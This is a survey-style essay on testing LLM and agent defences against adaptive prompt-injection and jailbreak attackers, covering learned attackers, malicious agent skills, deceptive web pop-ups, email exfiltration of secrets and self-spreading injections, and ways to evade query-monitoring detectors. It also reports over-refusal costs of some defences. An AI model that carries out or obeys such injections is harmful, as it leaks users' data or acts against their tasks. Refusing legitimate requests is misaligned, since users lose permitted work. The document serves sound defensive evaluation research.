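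### A new attacker for every defended model

Several teams in 2026 built adaptive attacks into their evaluations from the start. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, fine-tune a model so that its internal activity is the same whether or not a request is wrapped in an attack. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares this activity at about six tokens just before the model starts to answer. A rival method, BCT, instead trains the model to give the same answer in both cases.

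They trained a separate attacker with GRPO for each combination of model and defence. The injection attacker made about 19,200 attempts in training and got eight tries at each test example. The jailbreak attacker made about 1,800 and got 40 tries at each harmful request. Each cell below gives the attack success rate without a defence and then with ACT:

| Model | Injection, fixed | Injection, learned | Jailbreak, fixed | Jailbreak, learned |
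|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 1% | 96% → 59% | 63% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51% → 0% | 100% → 63% | 63% → 2% | 100% → 14% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% → 39% | 100% → 37% | 12% → 5% | 94% → 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91% → 34% | 91% → 50% | 30% → 1% | 97% → 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 77% → 2% | 100% → 96–100% | 74% → 11% | 88% → 33% |

ACT kept most of its effect against learned jailbreaks, but how much it kept against learned injections depended on the model. Measured by the proportion of attacks it prevented, ACT kept all of its effect on GPT-OSS-20B, about three quarters on Phi-4-reasoning, a little under 40% on the two Qwen models and practically none on Gemma. The fixed tests gave little indication of these differences, since ACT did equally well in them on Gemma and Qwen3-8B. The gap between ACT and BCT was also much smaller in the fixed tests. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections succeeded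 1% of the time against ACT and 3% against BCT, while learned ones succeeded 59% and 94% of the time. The jailbreak version of ACT lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 3 to 8 percentage points.

Some results suggest that the learned attackers were weaker than they could have been. On GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, the learned injections did slightly worse with eight tries than the fixed ones did on average with one. On Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, fixed jailbreaks succeeded 51% of the time and learned ones 36%. An attacker could have reused the fixed attacks, so the learned attacker was not the best response in these cases. Shah and colleagues also found that training the jailbreak attacker on 100 harmful requests worked less well than training it on 15, which also suggests a problem with the training.

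The same recipe achieved attack success rates of 88% to 100% against undefended models. But PISmith shows that training can work well against an easy target and stall against a hard one, so the 0% jailbreak success rates against ACT are promising but still need to be tested with a stronger attacker.

### Guards for agents

A coding agent can load *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work, and a malicious skill can make the agent leak data or damage files. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-as-Skill*, built a guard called SkillSonar that is itself a skill. Under its instructions, the agent checks each risky action against the user's task and then allows it, narrows it or asks the user to confirm it. An automated search improved the guard's wording by testing variants on 95 malicious skills.

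With the model GLM-5, SkillSonar cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 48% to 10%, and from 61% to 12% on two families of attack that the search had never used. A language model then rewrote the malicious skills over three rounds against the finished guard. This procedure succeeded 45.1% of the time without the guard and 22.9% with it, so SkillSonar stopped about half of the adapted attacks, compared with about four fifths of the fixed ones.

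The guard worked much better against some kinds of attack than others. The attack success rate fell from 43% to 8% for attacks on private data, but only from 53% to 43% for skills that misdescribe what they do. The second drop may be smaller because the guard judges an action partly by the skill's description of it.

Web agents did worse. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed harmless-looking pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. The text might say that the user's session had expired, while the button led to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a malicious download. In the adaptive version, a language model that knew how the defence worked rewrote the pop-up's wording and appearance over as many as ten rounds. Neither this attacker nor the one used against SkillSonar changed its weights. The figures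 show how often the agent completed the harmful action:

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adapted | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | | 92% | |
| WARD-2B (trained detector) | 87% | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| SnapGuard (screenshot check) | 16% | 81% | 24% | 78% |
| DeAction (compares actions with the task) | 70% | 74% | 61% | 88% |
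| ICD (examples of cautious behaviour) | 91% | 95% | 37% | 70% |

SnapGuard looked like the best defence because its image-complexity check flagged plain pages. Most of that protection disappeared once the attacker could change the page's appearance. DeAction lost little on the browser agent because it checks whether an action serves the user's task, which is harder to disguise than a page's appearance. It still blocked more than half of the attacks that requested a permission, but it also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

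Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. It caught all the attacks, but its false alarms on legitimate pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for the screenshot agent and 77% for the browser agent. They didn't run a new adaptive attack against the retrained detector, so the perfect detection rate applies only to attacks it had already seen.

An attacker also doesn't necessarily need access to the agent it wants to attack. When pages tuned against one model were reused against two others with the same defences, they succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average.

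### Learning, or just more attempts?

An adaptive attacker usually gets more tries than a fixed one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra tries. Bayoumi and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of adapting. Their layered defence wraps the user's message in markers, adds a safety reminder and then has the same model check its own answer for harm before releasing it. The attacker was a language model that had up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests and did not update its weights.

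On Qwen2.5-7B, the layered defence let through 9.7% of a fixed set of attacks and 45.0% of the adaptive ones. Without a defence, the figures were 34.0% and 74.3%. On a subset of 100 requests, the adaptive attack succeeded on 48 when the attacker could read the model's replies and 41 when it could not, while the fixed attacks succeeded on 11. Most of the increase over the fixed attacks therefore came from trying again.

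This is less surprising given that ten independent attempts, each with a 9.7% chance of success, would succeed at least once 64% of the time. The real figure was lower, presumably because some requests are harder than others. Vague or misleading refusals would therefore have done little to stop this attacker, but a limit on the number of attempts might have done a lot. The experiment doesn't cover attackers that update their weights, which may benefit more from feedback.

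Extra attempts can also change which defence looks best. On Llama-3.1-8B, a safety reminder and Spotlighting did about equally well against fixed attacks, letting through 8.0% and 7.0%. Against the ten-attempt attacker, they let through 16.3% and 31.3%. The layered defence did best against that attacker, at 11.7%, though its lead over the much simpler reminder could be due to chance. The layered defence also refused 26% of a set of safe but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 8% with no defence.

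### Developers' own tests

Developers can run adaptive attacks before releasing a model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's method. In the main scenario, an outsider sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the user asks Gemini to summarise recent emails. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the user's private information to the outsider. For each scenario, the team created 2,000 artificial conversations, each with a different secret. They tuned the attacks on some conversations and scored them on others, so an attack had to work on conversations and secrets that weren't used to tune it.

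Four automated methods generated the attacks. Two relied on the model's probabilities, which outsiders often can't see, and the team deliberately assumed that attackers faced no query limits or monitoring. One method used earlier successful attacks to generate thousands of varied new ones, which the team added to the training data for Gemini 2.5. In one example from the report, Gemini 2.5 recognises an attack and warns the user.

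The search by Nasr and colleagues beat the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in all 80 AgentDojo scenarios when the model had no further defence, with a median of 13 queries. The training didn't stop a new search on different tasks, whatever it achieved against Google's own attacks. The deployed product has additional safeguards that neither test included.

Other developers of defences now train the attacker and the defender together. *CoER* (2026) trains each side against the other's current and earlier versions, much like the nine rounds of training in Go. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) rewards its attacker for using a wide range of strategies, so that the defender learns to resist more than one. Nasr and colleagues note that, with images, training produced meaningful robustness only when new attacks were generated during training.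 In Go, training this way still did not stop newly trained attackers.

### Disputes over the numbers

Many of these attackers had very small budgets. SkillSonar's attacker had three rounds and the others had ten, while a determined criminal could make thousands of attempts. This doesn't undermine the result against SnapGuard, where the attack succeeded, but it can make other defences look stronger than they are, so SkillSonar's 22.9% and the layered defence's 11.7% on Llama are best read as minimums. However, the search in AgentDojo usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so continuing the same attack may add little.

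Automated graders can cause both overcounting and undercounting of successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues used one classifier both to tell the attacker when to stop and to score the result, so every false positive counted as a successful attack. If a grader marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, an attacker that never succeeds will appear to succeed on about 10% of requests with ten attempts at each, and on about 33% with 40. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of their grader's decisions by hand and found few mistakes, all of them false positives.

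A flawed score can also make an attack look weaker than it should, by training the attacker towards the wrong goal. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without really defeating the defence. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Google's test avoids most of the problem because a program can check whether the secret was sent.

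Comparing defences is harder still. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defences by their results, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. Direct comparisons within their competition can also mislead. With PromptGuard switched on, the share of submissions that succeeded rose on five of six models, from 9% to 24% on one of them. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. The scoring rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked kept submitting shorter versions, and the share of successful submissions partly reflected how long they continued.

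## When is it reasonable to assume the attacker will not retrain?

Researchers often give their attackers help that an outsider would lack, such as the hidden score that guided the attack on Data Sentinel or the unlimited queries in Google's tests of Gemini. If real attackers can't get such help with training, a defence that fails in the laboratory may still work in practice.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers accept implausible attacks while expecting defences to be almost perfect. Its main example is a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. A staff member makes extra requests as cover, so that opening a patient's file doesn't trigger an alarm. The attack assumes full access to the detection model, which doctors and nurses wouldn't normally have. Another version needs only part of the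 access log, but that still means about 24,700 of a week's 82,500 entries. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140.

They also reviewed four documented cases of attacks or security lapses in commercial systems, only one of which involved criminals. In all four, an attacker could query the model, or a copy of it, without limit. For instance, the email security company Proofpoint put its model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned, so researchers could send it many emails and train their own copy on the scores.

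Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found no incident involving adversarial examples in a public database of AI failures. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not confidently classify. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Of the rest, those they looked at closely used decades-old tricks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that academics carried out many of the supposedly real-world attacks, and that it is often unclear who else would want to.

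The slogan is stronger than this evidence supports. The detector would not have been uncertain about a page that fooled it completely, so the sample would have missed the best attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim. The data also predates the language models that now write and test attacks automatically.

More importantly, the slogan is about the gradients of the *victim's* model, but an eavesdropper who trains a traffic classifier needs only the gradients of its own model. Every learned attacker has, by definition, already trained a model. Evidence that most phishers don't use machine learning therefore doesn't show that an attacker who does won't train another.

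### Conditions that make retraining hard

Assuming that the attacker will not retrain is more reasonable when the attacker can't get something that training requires, such as data from the defended system. Anyone can run Tor and collect such data, but a company's intrusion detector is private. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that such detectors are not built to answer outsiders' queries, and that many constraints on network traffic limit how an attacker can alter it.

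An attacker may also get too little feedback to learn from. Eykholt and colleagues note that intruders may have to infer that they've been detected from indirect signs, such as their malware going silent. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which combines several layers of checks and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message helped.

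Limits on queries are less dependable. Eykholt and colleagues attacked an image classifier 100 times with each of two methods. Both always succeeded, after an average of 21 queries for the method that used gradients and 72 for the one that didn't. With Blacklight added, a detector that raises an alarm when a query closely resembles one of the last 50, the methods succeeded before detection only 7 and 13 times respectively. But they succeeded almost every time when the attacker put enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones. This takes longer, and the attacker has to guess how many past queries the detector stores. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) assesses such detectors less favourably.

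An attacker can also train a substitute model using only the answers to ordinary queries. Eykholt and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test a defence against it. Monitoring for repeated, similar queries may therefore do more to stop search than to stop an attacker from training a substitute.

The effect of a ban depends on how many queries the attack needs. Suppose each query has a 1% chance of getting the attacker banned. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro without added defences, and an attacker making 13 queries would avoid a ban 88% of the time (0.99¹³). An attacker who needed all 800 queries would avoid one only 0.03% of the time. But if a banned attacker can open a new account and carry on, 800 queries would use up only about eight accounts, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to get.

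Attacks may need more queries in practice than published counts suggest. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, papers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the same kinds of attack do worse against real cloud services.

### Should a test limit the attacker's budget?

Athalye and colleagues, and later Nasr and colleagues, hold that a test should measure the defence, not the attacker's resources. They treat a powerful attack as a tool for finding weaknesses, so it need not resemble what a criminal would do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker without gradients, who could repeatedly make random changes to a file and keep the version that works best. Gradients mainly save the tester time, since such an attacker might find the same weaknesses more slowly.

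Budgets also change, so a limit that is realistic today may not be in five years. This matters most for defences like cloaks, which nobody can update after release. One well-funded attacker can also share or sell a retrained model to people who could not have trained it themselves.

Defenders also can't learn an attacker's limits just by watching its attacks. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by its knowledge, capability and objective. They prove that, for linear models, a defender can't in general work out any one of these from a single observed attack, even if it knows the other two. Their method still found plausible attackers, and defences designed against them gained 90% to 100% of the improvement that knowing the true attacker would have brought. But this requires the attacker to keep behaving as it has so far.

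Eykholt and colleagues reply that people are discouraged from developing defences because a defence has to work against every attack, while an attack has to work only once. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023. The imbalance might instead mean that most proposed defences don't work.

The objection that real attackers are unlikely to retrain is a good reason to report what an attack requires, but it doesn't justify testing a defence without retraining the attacker. Someone deciding whether to deploy a defence needs to know how much harm to expect, which depends partly on whether attackers will find retraining worthwhile. Nobody can estimate that without first retraining an attacker and measuring what it requires.

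### Measuring the cost of retraining

A tester can choose a success rate, such as 80%, and report how many examples from the defended system, how many queries, how much computing and how many days the attacker needed to reach it again. These amounts vary widely. The classifiers of internet-connected devices largely recovered on one dataset after about four hours of disguised traffic, while the separately trained Go adversary took 1,401 GPU-days.

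Reporting only one of these quantities can mislead. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, recommend counting both an attack's queries and its running time on the attacker's own computers. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money and none counted human work.

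With these figures, a defender can estimate whether retraining would pay. If the attacker expects to make n more attempts, each success is worth v, and retraining raises the success rate from s0 to s1 at a cost of C, then retraining pays when

n × (s1 − s0) × v > C

Suppose that retraining costs $500 and raises an attacker's success rate from 5% to 90%. Over 1,000 attempts, retraining brings 850 extra successes, so it pays if each is worth more than 59 cents. If the defender bans the attacker after 20 attempts, it brings only 17 extra successes, and each must be worth more than $29. But if 100 attackers, each limited to 20 attempts, split the cost of one retrained model, the threshold falls to 29 cents. It is therefore most plausible that attackers will not retrain when the prize is small and few people want it, and least plausible when the attacker is a government that wants to monitor all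 traffic on a network.

### Changing the defence before the attacker catches up

A defender who can't prevent retraining may be able to make its results go out of date. Suppose that the attacker needs r days to recover after each change, that the defender changes the defence every u days, and that r is less than u. If the attacker succeeds at rate s0 until it recovers and at rate s1 afterwards, its average success is

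(r·s0 + (u − r)·s1) / u

With r = 2, s0 = 5% and s1 = 90%, weekly changes give (2 × 5% + 5 × 90%)/7, or about 66%. Changing the defence every two days gives 5%, because the attacker never has time to use what it has learned. To keep the average below a target T, the defender needs

u ≤ r × (s1 − s0) / (s1 − T)

which is about 2.4 days for a target of 20%. Here r includes the time the attacker takes to notice the change, collect data and train.

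The calculation assumes that each change forces the attacker to retrain from scratch, and that its success stays at s0 until it has fully recovered. Both assumptions favour the defender. The table compares them with two alternatives. In one, success rises steadily from 5% to 90% over the two days. In the other, experience with earlier versions lets the attacker recover in half a day.

| Defence changes every | Back to the start | Steady recovery | Half-day recovery |
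|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 5% | 48% | 69% |
| 3 days | 33% | 62% | 76% |
| 7 days | 66% | 78% | 84% |
| 30 days | 84% | 87% | 89% |

The assumption that each change to a defence sends the attacker back to the start matters most when changes are frequent, which is when the schedule appears to work best. To test the assumption, a researcher could train an attacker on several versions of a defence and then test it on the next one. If the attacker does no better on the new version than one that has never seen the defence, and takes just as long to recover, the assumption holds for that change.

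The evidence is mixed. Fresh random choices in Adaptive Traffic Camouflage did not hinder its attackers at all. New secrets in Dolos worked much better, even against an attacker trained on many other secrets. In Go, fine-tuning an old adversary was enough to beat a retrained KataGo. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that detectors which keep changing are especially hard to evade, but this too depends on how much of the attacker's knowledge still applies after each change.

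Recovery can also be fast. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) report in *Rapid Response* that people publicly broke Circuit Breakers, one of the best defences against jailbreaks at the time, within hours of its release. If r were six hours, weekly changes would leave the attacker with an average success rate of 87%.

Changing the defence often does little to protect information that attackers can store. An eavesdropper can record traffic on Monday, finish training on Wednesday and then classify Monday's recordings, even if the defence has since changed. The formula covers only attacks that must succeed against the defence in use when they are launched, such as a prompt injection.

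### Defences that learn from attacks

Some defences change in response to attacks instead of on a schedule. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, give a language-model agent a library of security rules that grows as attacks succeed. The process has three steps:

1. Before each task, the system finds up to three relevant rules, along with the more general rules above them, and adds them to the agent's instructions.
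2. After the task, a separate call to the same model reads the full record and judges whether the agent did anything harmful.
3. If it did, the model writes new rules saying what to look for and how to respond, and files them in the library.

The agent's weights never change. Le and colleagues compared Self-Evolving Defense (SED) with several defences that don't update, including Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens inputs, and SafeHarbor, which retrieves rules from a memory of known risks. The fixed attacks in the table are prompts written in advance. X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo are attackers that use language models to revise their prompts after seeing the agent's replies. The figures are attack success rates on harmful requests to an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

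| Defence | Fixed attacks | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 39.9% | 97.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 35.2% | 93.4% |
| SED | 3.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped about two thirds of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but almost none of AutoDAN-Turbo's. SED did far better, though its advantage was smaller on Kimi K3, which was harder to attack in the first place. There, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 10.4% of the time against SED and 12.2% against SafeHarbor.

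In a separate test on GLM-5.2, most of SED's benefit came from rules it had learned by the end of the first 100 requests. X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of requests without a defence, 13.4% when the researchers froze the library of rules at that point, and 9.4% when they let it keep growing.

The attacker had the last move on each request, because the library stayed fixed while the attacker revised its prompt. But it had a limited number of queries, and Le and colleagues don't report training an attacker's weights against SED. Such an attacker might learn to write prompts that retrieve the wrong rules. It might also learn to cause harm that the judge doesn't recognise, and SED would then never learn from the failure. Le and colleagues also cite attacks that plant false experiences in the memories of other self-updating agents.

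Updating takes the defender relatively little effort. In one test, the judge read the records of 1,424 tasks and found 96 harmful ones, from which the system derived 23 rules. The main risk to users is overcaution. On one set of legitimate tasks, the agent's score fell from 66.9% to 63.1% as SED learned from tasks the judge wrongly classed as harmful.

Peng and colleagues' rapid response method retrains the defence. The developer finds one successful example of each type of jailbreak, has a language model write 1,000 variations on it, and fine-tunes an input filter on the results. Across six types of jailbreak, this cut the success rate of new examples more than 240-fold. For altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the filter had seen only other codes, it cut the rate more than 15-fold.

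The defender moved last in this experiment. The researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance, and no attacker trained against the updated filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design attacks to get around it. They also say the method depends on the developer noticing and fixing jailbreaks quickly, and suits cases where each failure does little harm.

Developers can also look for attacks before anyone else uses them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning against the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker proposes an injection, runs it in a simulator, reads a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection several times before its final attempt. In one attack it found, a malicious email made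 the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI keeps the agent's reasoning private, so outside attackers can't train this way. The company deliberately gave its own attacker this unrealistic advantage because it may help find attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the attacks it found and released the new version to all Atlas users. It did not report success rates from before or after this training, or results for a new attacker trained against the released version. The company says it will keep repeating the process and that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

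Later results support that caution. *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained another internal attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play. In September 2026 the company disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). This happened only in simulation, where agents copied the injections into their own emails and files. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist these injections, but will need to train new attackers against those models to find out whether the training worked.

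### How to word a claim

A developer can avoid much of this dispute by stating which attackers a result covers. Three short forms would be enough for most purposes:

- **Frozen attacker only:** "This attack, trained before the defence existed, fell from X to Y. We did not retrain it."
- **Retrained within a stated budget:** "After training on N examples from the defended system, with Q queries, C hours of computing and T days of work, the attacker reached Y. Its success had (or had not) levelled off."
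- **Any attacker within a stated set:** "No attacker that sees only these observations can succeed more often than Y, provided that these assumptions hold."

The results for rapid response so far support only a claim about frozen attackers, covering attacks chosen before the filter was updated. The published results for SED support a claim about attackers that revise prompts within a fixed number of queries, and that claim should include the fact that nobody retrained the attackers' weights. Random padding in the earlier two-website example supports the broadest claim, that no classifier that sees the packet count of a single visit can be right more than 75% of the time if the padding is independent and the sites are equally likely. For a defence that changes on a schedule, the developer should also state how often it changes and how long an attacker trained on earlier versions took to recover.
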